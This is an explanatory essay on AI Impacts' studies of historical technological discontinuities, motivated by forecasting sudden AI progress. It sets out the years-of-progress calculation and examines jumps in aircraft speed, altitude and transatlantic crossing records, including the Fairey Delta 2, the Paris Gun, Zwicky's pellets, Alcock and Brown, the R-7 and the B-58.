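# AI Impacts' case studies of sudden jumps in flight speed, altitude and Atlantic crossing speed

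## How AI Impacts turned a record into years of progress

AI Impacts is a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop and its possible effects. From 2015 its researchers searched the history of technology for discontinuities, which are jumps in a record beyond its past trend. They measured each jump in years of progress, calculated as the time the gain would have taken on the past trend minus the time it actually took. Katja Grace led the work, with Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo as the other main authors. By April 2020 they had examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, among them bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. Four of the areas belong wholly or partly to the history of flight: aircraft speed records, the greatest height reached by man-made objects, the fastest passenger crossings of the Atlantic, and the fastest delivery of a military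 payload across it, which followed the passenger record until the first intercontinental missile in 1957.

AI Impacts studied old records because of a disagreement about AI. Some thinkers expect a sudden leap on the way to human-level systems, while others expect steady progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains why the difference matters. A leap would make advanced AI more likely to arrive sooner than forecasters predict, to shift power abruptly and to be dangerous. It would also make research on how to get warning and prepare more worthwhile than research on when present trends will reach human level. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human abilities) adds that a large discontinuity is arguably necessary for one party to gain a decisive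 advantage over all others. The researchers wanted to use the frequency of past jumps as a baseline for the chance of a leap in AI, then raise or lower it using evidence specific to AI.

### Where the cases came from

Much of the raw material came from the public. AI Impacts (2015) offered $50 to $500 for each good example of abrupt progress submitted until November 2016. The group knew of two good cases at the time, high-temperature superconductors and nuclear weapons. It estimated that nuclear weapons represented about 6,000 years of earlier progress in explosive power, which later work raised to nearly 7,000. It would pay more for jumps that were larger, happened within a year or so, and affected a broad class of things rather than, say, one version of one program. *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015), in *Discover* magazine, reported the offer and the cut-offs of 10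 and 100 years, which the project still used five years later.

Other suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, from acquaintances, and from image searches for graphs with abrupt bends. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes the procedure as of December 2019, reports around ninety suggestions in all, about fifty of them still unexamined or unfinished. Suggestions rarely came with a metric. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for instance, might have changed the pounds of cotton that one worker cleaned in a day, the cost of cleaning it, or the number of injuries. The researchers picked metrics that somebody plausibly cared about and that they could find data for, and threw out contrived ones (their example is the number of live fish in Times Square). They also excluded first appearances because these are uninformative. The first scooter of a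 given make, for example, takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress on a flat trend.

Grace and her colleagues searched for jumps, so their collection contains more of them than a fair sample would. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, which limits what readers can infer from them about AI. In the online discussion of the results, a member of the project called this selection method a major limitation and wrote that the team could have said much more about how likely discontinuities are if it had used a random sample instead of a brainstormed one.

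### The calculation

AI Impacts began with a list of dated records. When sources gave a range, the researchers entered the figure they were confident of, so "10 to 12" in 1909 was recorded as 10. When they knew only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015. A record could count as a possible discontinuity only if there were at least two earlier records, since otherwise there was no trend to compare it with.

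For each new record, a researcher decided where the current trend began. If a metric stayed flat from 1900 to 1967 and climbed steeply afterwards, the trend used for a 1992 record might start in 1967. The researchers also classified each trend as linear, adding the same amount each year, or exponential, growing by the same percentage each year. They treated a series as linear if it did not curve upward, and leaned toward exponential in doubtful cases. They generally did not search for other curves that might fit better.

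They took the rate of progress from the first and last points of the chosen trend, and did not fit a line to all the points. The records in between therefore affect the answer only through the researcher's eye, when he or she decides where the trend starts and what shape it has. With a linear trend the calculation is:

jump = (new − last) / r − elapsed years, where r = (last − first) / (years between them)

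With an exponential trend, natural logarithms take the place of differences:

jump = ln(new / last) / g − elapsed years, where g = ln(last / first) / (years between them)

In an example from AI Impacts, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and is now at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of growth at the old rate. Only five years passed, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress.

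If this trend had begun at 400 units, a century before the 600-unit record, a straight line between those two points would still rise by two units a year, and the jump would still be 95 years. An exponential curve between them would grow by about 0.41% a year, since g = ln(600/400)/100 ≈ 0.00405. Rising from 600 to 800 would then take ln(800/600)/0.00405 ≈ 71 years, and the jump would shrink to about 66 years. An exponential curve steepens as it rises, so for any rising record it gives a smaller jump than a straight line through the same two points.

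Because the formula subtracts the elapsed years, it counts only progress that came earlier than expected. If a record stands for a century and the next one makes up all the expected progress at once, the jump is zero, however abrupt the change.

When records come in a burst, the rate of progress itself may have changed. The researchers started a new trend only after two discontinuities in a row, at the third point, so they still measured the record after a single jump against the old, slow rate. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, stood 62.5 metres tall when the previous record was 13 metres. The Meidum Pyramid added about 29 metres some forty years later and counted as a jump of 1,074 years, because nearly all of the period used to calculate the rate came before Djoser, when progress was slow.

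### Thresholds, robustness and the summary spreadsheet

A jump of 10 to 100 years is a moderate discontinuity, and one of at least 100 years is a large discontinuity. These labels don't show whether the past trend was clear enough to make the jump surprising, so the project used human judgment to assess that separately. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) called a discontinuity robust if it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. A short, sparse or noisy series therefore needs a bigger jump to qualify. She did not count the Meidum pyramid as robust because the trend after Djoser's pyramid was unclear.

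Her judgment shortened the list considerably. The researchers counted 39 of the 88 discontinuities as large, but only 14 as both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, since one event can break several records. Another five events produced robust jumps of moderate size, including the 1956 flight of the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet.

The public summary spreadsheet lists the inputs and the conclusion for every discontinuity. In its column names, *t* stands for a date and *m* for the measured value. The George Washington Bridge in New York, whose main span broke the world record in 1931, shows how to read a row.

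| Column | Meaning | George Washington Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| t1, m1 | First record in the current trend | 1826, 577 feet |
| tl, ml | Last record before the jump | 1929, 1,850 feet |
| ta, ma | The new record | 1931, 3,501 feet |
| exp | Weight on the exponential reading, from 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| Years of past progress that occurred at once | The headline result | 132 |
| Weighted averages | Blends of the linear and exponential results | 101 (linear), 92 (geometric) |
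| Clear trend divergence? | Grace's judgment of robustness | Yes |

The headline figure comes from the reading with more weight, which here is the linear one. The record had grown by 12.4 feet a year for 103 years, so a gain of 1,651 feet equalled about 134 years of progress, minus the two years that had passed. The exponential formula gives 54 years from the same inputs. The linear reading therefore makes the bridge a large discontinuity and the exponential reading makes it a moderate one, and the two weighted averages fall on either side of the 100-year line. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses the same bridge, in metres, to illustrate the method.

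The starting point matters even more. If the researcher had started the trend with the 236-foot span of 1377, the linear result would have been about 560 years. That choice would have been hard to defend because the medieval data are so thin, but it shows how much the answer depends on decisions the researcher makes before calculating anything. A large jump may also not be robust. The Great Suspension Bridge of 1834 has a headline figure of 403 years, three times that of the George Washington Bridge, but Grace did not count it as robust because the records before it were sparse and their trend unclear.

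### Objections to the unit

One reader of Grace's post objected to measuring jumps in calendar years. The reader argued that recent technologies improve quickly, so a new one must make a far greater leap than an old one did to be a century ahead of the previous trend. The reader proposed using some measure of general technological progress instead, and suspected that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the deep learning boom, would then count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts found that AlexNet's jump was less than ten years when measured in calendar years, though it had only two years of earlier competition results for comparison.

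The arithmetic supports the objection, because the same improvement counts for more years when earlier progress was slower. If a metric doubles once a century, a twofold improvement overnight is a 100-year jump. If it doubles every two years, a 100-year jump takes fifty doublings, or an improvement of about a quadrillion times. AI Impacts' own cases show the same pattern. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure then in existence by two metres, on a trend that began in 10,000 BC, and this counted as a large discontinuity of 138 years. In 1999 physicists improved the group index of light, which measures how far a material slows a pulse of light, by a factor of nearly 5,900, but this counted as a moderate discontinuity of 37 years. AI Impacts put the visible jump in the strength of chess programs in 2007 at a little over five years.

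Grace also noticed that seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960. We would expect this if the objection were right, but nine events are too few to settle it.

Still, calendar years are the natural unit for the question that prompted the project. Somebody preparing for a new technology wants to know how many years earlier than expected it might come, and a ten-year jump removes ten years of warning whether the metric doubles in two years or two hundred. The proposed replacement would need an index of general technological progress, which would be at least as open to dispute as the trends it was meant to correct. The spreadsheet already includes two simpler remedies, the factor by which each record rose and the jump as a share of the trend's length. Beauvais is very small on both (a rise of 1%, and a jump equal to 1% of the trend), while the slow-light result stands out.

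Another reader asked why the project used the same timescale for every activity, and why it classed jumps only as significant or insignificant. Korzekwa's essay doesn't address either reader's objection, but it comes closest to a defence. He admits that the team had disagreed about what they were trying to learn, and that he had been confused about it himself. They wanted both to describe how technology had advanced and to find out how well a forecaster at the time would have done by extending the trend. They settled mainly on description, partly because it needs no guesses about an imaginary forecaster and makes technologies easier to compare, which a common unit helps with despite its faults.

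Korzekwa also concedes that describing past progress this way can mislead. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, worked very badly and failed within weeks. The second, in 1866, performed about as well as a good cable of its day, so the formula gives a jump of more than 1,300 years. A forecaster in the early 1860s would have done better to estimate when someone would get an ordinary cable working. Hindsight can also change which trend appears to fit. While steamships held the Atlantic record, it was unclear whether their progress was linear or exponential, and only later ships showed that it was linear.

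Allowing only two curve shapes can matter more than any of this. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven moderate discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 on the usual readings, but none if the past trend is treated as a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates toward infinity at a fixed date. Treating the trend as a hyperbola also shrinks the jump made by the *Great Eastern*, a civilian steamship of 1858 about five times as heavy as any before it, from around 400 years to 11 or 13.

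The measure is therefore more reliable for identifying records a decade or more ahead of their trend than for identifying records a century ahead. Under the exponential formula, five of the ten large robust events remain above 100 years: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and, by one year, the first non-stop transatlantic flight of 1919. The Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of 1918, falls to about 60 years, the George Washington Bridge to 54, a superconductor found in 1987 to about 33, the first intercontinental missile to 28 and the second telegraph cable to 12. For these last five, the researchers thought the linear reading more likely, so they favored the larger figures it gives. None of the ten events falls below ten years on either reading.

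## Aircraft speed records and the greatest height reached

AI Impacts found one discontinuity in the official air speed record, a jump of 19 years in 1956. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) uses only the official records from Wikipedia's list, which AI Impacts did not verify. AI Impacts understood the list to cover crewed aircraft of all classes that can take off under their own power. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI) sets the rules for official records and ratifies claims. The series runs from the Wright brothers' first flight in December 1903, two years before the FAI existed, to the flight of the American SR-71 reconnaissance plane in July 1976, which reached 2,193 mph and is still the record.

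### The Fairey Delta 2

The jump came from the Fairey Delta 2, a triangular-winged British jet that the Fairey Aviation Company built to research flight near and above the speed of sound. On 10 March 1956 the test pilot Peter Twiss flew it at 1,132 mph near Chichester in southern England. An American F-100C fighter had set the previous record, 822 mph, less than seven months earlier.

The trend starts with the Wrights at 6.82 mph, so the record had risen by 815 mph in just under 52 years, or about 15.8 mph a year. At that rate, the extra 310 mph would have taken 19.6 years. It took half a year, which puts the flight 19 years ahead of the linear trend. If the trend is treated as exponential, the record had grown by about 9.3% a year and the flight was only 3 years ahead, too little to count as a discontinuity.

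The data fit a linear trend better than an exponential one. The record rose by about 14 mph a year from 1913 to 1923, 16 from then until 1934, 15 until 1945 and 22 until 1955. Over the same period its percentage growth fell from more than 7% a year to about 3%, whereas an exponential trend would have kept a constant percentage. The starting point matters little. The figure of 6.82 mph is the Wrights' speed over the ground into a gusty wind. They put their speed through the air at about 31 mph, and starting from that speed would make the jump a little under 20 years. A trend that starts with the first official record after the Second World War, in November 1945, gives between 13 and 14. Grace could judge this modest jump robust because there were about sixty earlier records to compare it with.

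Progress also sped up, from an average of 16 mph a year before the Fairey Delta 2 to 129 mph a year from then until 1965, according to AI Impacts. The second figure starts from the 822 mph record of 1955, so it includes the Fairey's leap. Without that leap, growth from 1956 to 1965 was about 103 mph a year, still more than six times the old rate. The researchers allowed for the change by starting a new trend once in the series. If they had kept measuring from 1903, the American YF-12A's 1965 record would have counted as a second jump, of about 11 years' progress. Growth then slowed, and the SR-71's record eleven years later was only 123 mph higher.

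In November 1947 Chuck Yeager reached 891 mph in the Bell X-1, an American rocket plane that a larger aircraft carried aloft and released. By 1954 a later version, the X-1A, had exceeded 1,600 mph, much faster than Twiss flew. These flights were not official records. If the series included all crewed aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2 would set no record, so its jump would disappear. One of the rocket planes might show a jump instead, but its size would depend on the flights in between, which AI Impacts did not collect.

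The 19-year figure therefore applies to aircraft that take off by themselves and fly under official observation. The Fairey was a real advance, since a plane that another aircraft must carry into the air has few uses. But anyone who followed the rocket planes in 1955 knew that a pilot could fly at nearly twice the official record, and would have been less surprised by the Fairey than the figure implies.

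### Six jumps in height

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) has a much broader scope, covering any object that human technology sent upward, with height measured from the ground at the launch site. It counts objects whether or not anyone meant to launch them, including thrown rocks and the debris of gunpowder explosions. It excludes mountaineers, people gliding down from towers, and objects tied to birds.

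A rising object passes through every height on the way up, so strictly speaking the altitude record never jumps. The researchers therefore assigned the greatest height of a short flight to its date. For journeys of more than a day, they entered the heights they knew of and otherwise estimated them roughly once a year. They called this method ad hoc, but found that it affected only the last of the six jumps.

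The table gives each jump under AI Impacts' preferred interpretation. The next column shows the result of the other formula for the same inputs from the summary spreadsheet.

| Year | Object | Height | Jump in years | Other reading | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1784 | Balloon | 4 km | 1,032 (linear) | 300 | No |
| 1803 | Balloon | 7.28 km | 1,693 (linear) | 377 | No |
| 1918 | Paris Gun shell | 42.3 km | 227 (linear) | 60 | Yes |
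| 1942 | V-2 rocket | 85 km | 120 (linear) | 9 | No |
| 1944 | V-2 rocket | 174.6 km | 11 (exponential) | 36 | No |
| 1957 | Pellets, one day after launch | 864,000 km | 35 (exponential) | about 10,200 | Yes |

The two balloon jumps are so large because almost nothing is known about earlier heights. The trend starts with a rough estimate of 200 metres in 200 BC and ends on 1 December 1783, when Jacques Charles rose to 2,700 metres in a hydrogen balloon. This is an average gain of 1.26 metres a year, so the 1,300 metres that another balloon added in June 1784 count as more than a thousand years of progress. The true history may have been quite different, since AI Impacts estimated that an explosion at a gunpowder store in 1280 threw debris about 2.5 km up, and could not rule out that ancient silk kites had climbed one or two kilometres.

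The researchers argued that the 1784 jump would still be large if the earlier rate of progress had been ten times higher, and it would, though only just, at 103 years. They did not search thoroughly for records between 1784 and 1803, but they defended the 1803 jump by arguing that even if the gain had come evenly over those two decades, each year would have brought about 85 years of extra progress. Grace counted neither balloon jump as robust because the earlier data were too sparse to show a trend, though she hesitated over the one in 1803.

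### The Paris Gun

Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from about 75 miles away in 1918. *Paris Gun*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of spaceflight, describes a rail-mounted gun 34 metres long that used 180 kg of powder to fire a 120 kg shell. The shell flew for 170 seconds and peaked at about 40 km. AI Impacts used a peak of 42.3 km, and using the lower figure would make the jump about 20 years smaller.

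Grace (2020) gives the height of the previous record, also from a German gun, as around one mile. This must be a slip, because Charles's balloon had already passed a mile in 1783. The spreadsheet lists 16,959 metres, or more than ten miles, for a 38 cm naval gun of 1914 known as "Max". By those figures, the record rose by about 110 metres a year from 1783 to 1914. At that rate, the Paris Gun's extra 25.3 km would have taken 231 years. It took four, so the jump represents 227 years of progress beyond the earlier trend. The exponential formula gives about 60 years. The researchers gave the exponential reading a weight of 0.48, so they were almost evenly split between calling the jump large and calling it moderate.

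The heights listed for guns are partly calculated. For small weapons, the researchers often used the height a shot would reach if fired straight up. For rare, immobile guns like this one, they used written records or calculated the height from the range. Without air resistance, a vertical shot climbs twice as high as one fired at 45 degrees, so the assumed firing angle can change a gun's record by a factor of two.

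Grace was unsure why the gun shot so much higher than earlier weapons. Her best guess is that the German army wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted a poor weapon in exchange for range. According to *Paris Gun*, the army fired 351 shells in about five months, killing 256 people. Each barrel lasted only 65 shots, and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. If Grace is right, such a shot had been feasible for some time, but nobody had thought it worth making. The gun's construction supports this explanation, since the builders bored out existing 38 cm naval guns, the same calibre as Max, and fitted long inner barrels. Grace concludes that the height record may have reflected changing demand for things that happened to go high more than changes in technology.

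A more serious problem is that other objects had passed 17 km well before 1914. From the 1890s, meteorologists sent up sounding balloons, small unmanned balloons carrying instruments. A French one approached 15 km in 1893, and a German one called *Cirrus* climbed to almost 22 km before the end of the decade. On 1 September 1910, a balloon from Huron, South Dakota, reached 30.4 km, and soon afterwards one from the observatory at Pavia, Italy, reached about 37 km.

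These balloons clearly fit AI Impacts' definition of a man-made object. The researchers knew that their main source, Wikipedia's list of flight altitude records, might not cover every unmanned balloon, but they judged the data for this period relatively complete and expected any gaps to be mostly military projectiles. They considered that gradual progress between 1893 and 1918 could have made the gun's jump smaller, but thought it fairly unlikely that they would have missed all of it.

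The balloon flights make the jump much smaller. If the Huron flight is the previous record, the Paris Gun is 47 years ahead of a linear trend and just under 10 years ahead of an exponential one. With the Pavia flight, the figures fall to roughly 15 years and less than 3. The gun still held the record, but by about 5 km instead of 25. It no longer belongs among the ten events that Grace judged both large and robust, and it is doubtful that it would count as robust.

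Some of the lost progress shifts to other jumps. Measured against the French flight of 1893, *Cirrus* was 50 to 60 years ahead of the linear trend, although a fuller list of early sounding balloons might break that lead into smaller steps. The 1944 jump also grows, from 11 years to more than 20, because starting its trend from 37 km instead of Max's 17 km in 1914 makes earlier progress look slower.

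Germany developed the V-2, its Second World War rocket weapon, partly because its army wanted a replacement for the Paris Gun, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned. On 3 October 1942 a V-2 test roughly doubled the gun's height record, which had stood for 24 years. This was a jump of 120 years under the linear formula but 9 years under the exponential one, which is below the threshold for any discontinuity. Grace did not count it as robust because another huge jump had come just before it, leaving the trend unclear. In June 1944 a V-2 launched vertically doubled the record again and became the first object to pass 100 km, the usual modern boundary of space. Grace was undecided about this jump and left it off the robust list.

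### Zwicky's pellets

In October 1957, the month the first satellite was launched, the astronomer Fritz Zwicky used a rocket and shaped charges (explosives that focus their blast in one direction) to fire small metal pellets away from the Earth. AI Impacts estimates that at least one, about a centimetre across, escaped Earth's gravity and was still moving at around 10 km a second as it left. The record height of 864,000 km is that speed multiplied by the 86,400 seconds in a day. The previous record was about 1,340 km, set two months earlier by the Soviet R-7 missile.

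Rocket heights had grown by about 18.5% a year, compounded continuously, since the first V-2 record of 1942. At that pace a 645-fold increase takes 35 years. The R-7 figure is uncertain, but the missile probably did not pass 3,000 km, and even measured from that height the pellets' jump would be about 23 years. If their whole estimated journey, to the far side of the Sun, is counted as one step, the jump rises to 66 years. All three estimates are between 10 and 100 years, and Grace considered the jump robust because it looks extreme even on a logarithmic scale.

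All of them also assume that the pellets escaped, though nobody tracked them. AI Impacts found no one who disputed that they were the first man-made objects to orbit the Sun or who proposed another candidate. But standard chronologies list the Soviet probe Luna 1, launched on 2 January 1959, as the first man-made object to reach escape velocity and the first to orbit the Sun. This at least implicitly contradicts the claim for Zwicky's pellets, although nobody has shown that they fell back.

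The answer matters more for who gets the credit than for whether the record departed from its trend. Luna 1 flew past the Moon within days of its launch. Even without the pellets, the height record would still have been about 29 years ahead of the old trend in January 1959, though earlier attempts to reach the Moon may have made part of that gain in smaller steps.

AI Impacts looked less closely at later records. Objects circling the Sun take years to reach their greatest distance from the Earth, and the orbital data are often missing. The researchers thought it implausible that by 1960 any object had gone ten times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and argued that even that distance would have been a jump of less than ten years.

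### Heights reached by people

In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), Jeffrey Heninger applied the same method to the greatest height reached by a person. He measured from sea level and included mountaineers. The Inca reached 6,739 metres in about 1500, when they sacrificed three children on the summit of Llullaillaco, a South American volcano. Archaeologists found the mummies in 1999. The balloon flight of 1803 went only 541 metres higher. Heninger did not calculate a jump for it, because nobody knows how Inca climbers' records had progressed. In the study of man-made objects, the same flight is the largest jump.

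No one set a new height record between 1935 and 1951. Heninger guesses this was because the Second World War drew research toward other work. Air-launched rocket planes then set six records in ten years, raising the record from 24 km to about 52 km. On 12 April 1961, Yuri Gagarin reached 327 km in the Soviet spacecraft Vostok 1. This was 23 years ahead of the rocket planes' exponential trend, which grew by just under 8% a year.

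The last two of those six records belonged to the X-15, an American rocket plane that was improving faster than its predecessors. Measured against the X-15's pace alone, Gagarin's flight came only 5 years early. Heninger preferred the longer trend because the X-15 had set just two records before Gagarin's flight, one of them only two weeks earlier. As with the Fairey Delta 2, the jump also depends on a narrow category, in this case crewed flight. Uncrewed rockets had gone above 1,000 km in 1957, so by 1961 the open question was when someone would put a person on one.

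Apollo 8 carried three astronauts to the Moon in December 1968 and raised the altitude record from 1,369 km to 377,349 km. This was 5 years ahead of the trend in the three records set from 1964 to 1966, or 19 years ahead if the trend starts with Gagarin's flight in 1961. Starting in 1961 cuts the growth rate by almost two thirds, because the record rose only from 327 km to 336 km over the next three and a half years.

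Heninger chose the later start and did not count Apollo 8 as a robust discontinuity, because he reasoned that three records were enough for people to suspect an exponential trend. He let three recent records replace the older trend for Apollo 8, but did not let two recent records replace it for Gagarin. This distinction is defensible, but the result depends entirely on it. Following the recent pace in both cases leaves no jump of ten years, and using the longer trend in both leaves two. Only Gagarin's flight counts as a robust jump, although it multiplied the record by about six and Apollo 8 multiplied it by about 276.

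## The fastest crossings of the Atlantic

An aircraft can set an airspeed record over a few miles, but to set the Atlantic record it has to cross an ocean. AI Impacts found seven jumps in the Atlantic record between 1493 and 1974. Grace judged only one of them robust, the first non-stop flight, which John Alcock and Arthur Brown made in June 1919. That flight was so far ahead of earlier crossings largely because aircraft could not compete for the record until they could cross the whole ocean.

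The researchers measured average speed in knots instead of days of travel, which roughly corrects for routes of different lengths. They counted any real craft that could very probably have delivered a living person, so "passenger" includes pilots and crew. Every record-holder did carry somebody. The researchers used the routes people took and did not estimate how fast a craft might have been on a better one. They did not verify the data.

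### The records and the seven jumps

The researchers start their search for jumps with Columbus, because his voyages are the first with fairly detailed descriptions. They also collected some figures for Viking ships and for drifting across the ocean to establish the earlier trend. The fastest trips they knew of between 1493 and 1841 came from a database of more than 36,000 slave-ship voyages, which they combined with the distances between ports. Only three of these voyages set records, and all three were so much faster than the rest that the researchers suspected errors or unusual ships. They had no data for other kinds of ship, so they did not look for jumps in this period.

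From 1841 to 1909, every record belongs to a steamship that held the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner in regular Atlantic service. Shipping companies competed hard for the title, and the series has 56 records in those 68 years. AI Impacts considered these data probably accurate and complete for passenger steamships, though other kinds of ship might have been faster. From 1919 onward, the series has only eight records, all held by aircraft. The researchers found these in scattered sources and stopped when moderate searching turned up no more.

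The table gives the published jumps, which assume an exponential trend for Columbus and a linear trend for the rest. It also shows, beside them, the size of each jump under the other trend.

| Year | Craft | Knots | Jump in years | Other reading | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 | about 2,170 | No: trend too short, nobody trying |
| 1884 | *Oregon*, a steamship | 18.6 | 10 | 8 | No: very small, perhaps noise |
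| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's bomber | 106 | 351 | 101 | Yes |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 | 14 | No: few records, trend had changed |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 | 12 | No: few records, trend had changed |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 | 2 behind trend | Undecided: short trend, long gap |
| 1974 | SR-71 | 1,569 | 21 | 7 | Undecided: few records, unclear trend |

The largest jump, on Columbus's second voyage, is the least informative about technology. Columbus averaged 3.29 knots on his first voyage, and the trend before it starts at 2.72 knots in the year 999. Because speed had risen so little in five centuries, a second voyage only 4% faster than the first would have counted as a century ahead of the trend. AI Impacts suggests that the second crossing was faster because of ordinary variation between voyages, the crew's experience, and the fact that Columbus was now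 intentionally sailing to the place where he landed.

The *Oregon* barely qualifies, since its lead was 9.96 years by exact dates, which rounds up to ten. It also beat its own record, set on an eastbound crossing two weeks earlier. Among westbound crossings alone, which are usually slower because of the wind and the Gulf Stream, the *Oregon* was about eight years ahead.

### Why the 1919 flight was so far ahead

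The speed record for liners crossing the Atlantic rose from 10.98 knots in August 1841 to 26.06 knots in September 1909, or 0.221 knots a year. Alcock and Brown then flew a modified Vickers Vimy, a British First World War bomber, from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots. At the liners' rate, the extra 80 knots would have taken 361 years. The flight came just under ten years after the 1909 record, so it was 351 years ahead of the liner trend. An exponential trend, with growth of 1.27% a year, gives a jump of about 101 years instead.

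As Korzekwa noted, only later ships showed which trend fits. In 1875, halfway through the period, the record was about 15 knots, closer to the exponential curve's 17 than to the straight line's 18.5, so a forecaster in 1919 had some reason to prefer the exponential curve. But the last liner to take the record for ships, the *United States*, averaged 35.59 knots in 1952. The straight line from 1841 to 1909 gives almost exactly that speed for 1952, while the exponential curve gives about 45 knots. The straight line therefore better describes how ships progressed, which makes 351 years the better figure for that purpose.

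Whether we measure speed or time matters even more. On a route of 3,000 nautical miles, the liners' record speeds give crossing times of 11.4 days in 1841 and 4.8 days in 1909, and the bomber's speed gives 1.2 days. If crossing times had kept falling by the same amount each year, ships would have matched the bomber in 1947, and the jump would be only 28 years. That trend could not have continued for long, since it reaches a crossing time of zero in 1959. The exponential formula gives 101 years for either measure, because it depends only on ratios.

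Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent study, measured the time taken to travel around the world. When aircraft took that record from ships and trains in 1931, they were 11 years ahead of a linear trend and 40.5 years ahead of an exponential one. The comparable figures for Atlantic crossings are 28 and 101 years. The round-the-world record had been improving faster than the Atlantic one before aircraft took it, and aircraft cut the time by a smaller factor. Aircraft flying around the world can also land along the way, so range may have held them back less.

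Grace attributes the Atlantic jump to this limit on range. Aircraft speed could not affect the record until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles over water without stopping. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph (26 knots), roughly the average speed of the record liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. In fact it was probably not ahead at all, because, as Grace points out, this estimate compares the Flyer's brief top speed with a ship's average over thousands of miles.

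But the first planes could fly only hundreds of feet. Engineers made planes faster while extending their range enough to cross an ocean. From the Flyer's 26 knots to the bomber's 106, speed rose by about 5 knots a year, more than twenty times as fast as the liner record had been rising. This progress didn't affect the Atlantic record until the bomber's crossing in June 1919, so the record rose in a single jump.

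A few weeks before Alcock and Brown, another crew crossed the Atlantic by air in several stages. Their longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days. That was more than twice as long as the liner *Mauretania* had taken in 1909, when it crossed in under four and a half days.

The war may have made the jump larger. The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, had offered a large cash prize for the flight but suspended it during the fighting, and several teams prepared to compete when the war ended. Without the war, someone might have crossed earlier in a slower plane.

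### The R-7 missile and the question of foresight

A similar jump came in August 1957 with the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, the Soviet R-7. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the missile travelled at about 10,000 knots, which put it about 500 years ahead of the earlier trend. Grace roughly calculates that it cut the shortest time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

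Range and speed are separate achievements for a plane, which can cross an ocean slowly if it carries enough fuel. A ballistic missile has no such choice. Its engines burn only at the start, and for most of its flight it moves like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees travels a distance of

R = v² / g

where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it needs a launch speed of about 9,800 knots, of which about 6,900 knots is motion along the ground. Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic would therefore have been many times faster than the planes of its day. AI Impacts calculated that the R-7's jump would fall below 100 years only if it flew slower than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 km.

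The jump also required a technology that could not yet compete with planes but was improving faster than they were. Grace notes that if rockets had improved only as quickly as planes, transatlantic missiles would have arrived much later, or equally fast planes much earlier, and the record would have risen smoothly.

She argues that someone watching the trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and the speed a rocket needed to reach another continent was known from physics. A forecaster could have calculated the size of the jump and estimated its date from the progress of rockets.

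Similarly, anyone who knew how fast the best long-range planes flew could have estimated the speed of the 1919 crossing. The main uncertainty was when planes would have enough range. The newspaper's prize and the competing teams show that some people already thought a crossing would be possible soon. The flight was centuries ahead of the trend in ships, but it was much less surprising to people who followed aviation.

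That kind of foresight depends on knowing which rival technology to watch. In 1890 there was no aircraft speed trend to extend. Sempere similarly argues that nobody could have predicted rockets' effect on the round-the-world record by extending the progress of ships. A forecaster can predict such a jump only once the new technology exists and is improving, which for planes meant about sixteen years' warning.

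### The supersonic flight missing from the data

The Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, crossed the Atlantic at 1,035 knots in 1973. The previous record in the data was 486 knots, from October 1958. AI Impacts recognised that the fifteen-year gap was a weakness, but argued that the Concorde would still have been about twenty years ahead even if they had missed a 1965 record as fast as the best subsonic crossing of 1979. This argument fails if an earlier crossing was supersonic. The researchers had not found one but could not rule it out.

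On 26 May 1961, a crew of three led by Major William Payne flew a B-58 Hustler, an American supersonic bomber, from New York to Paris. FAI's *William R. Payne (USA)* lists the flight as a ratified record at 1,753 km/h, or about 947 knots. Press' *Atlantic Record* (1961), a newspaper report, gives a time of just under three hours and twenty minutes and mentions that the bomber refuelled in the air. The B-58 belongs in the series because AI Impacts' definition does not exclude refuelling or military aircraft, and the record-holder of 1919 was also a converted bomber.

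Adding the B-58's crossing to the data moves the jump from 1973 to 1961. The trend that AI Impacts used for the Concorde starts at 138 knots in 1937 and reaches 486 knots in 1958, a rise of 16.4 knots a year. The B-58 was 461 knots faster than the 1958 record, equal to 28.1 years of progress at that rate. Only 2.6 years had passed, so the B-58 was about 25 years ahead of the trend.

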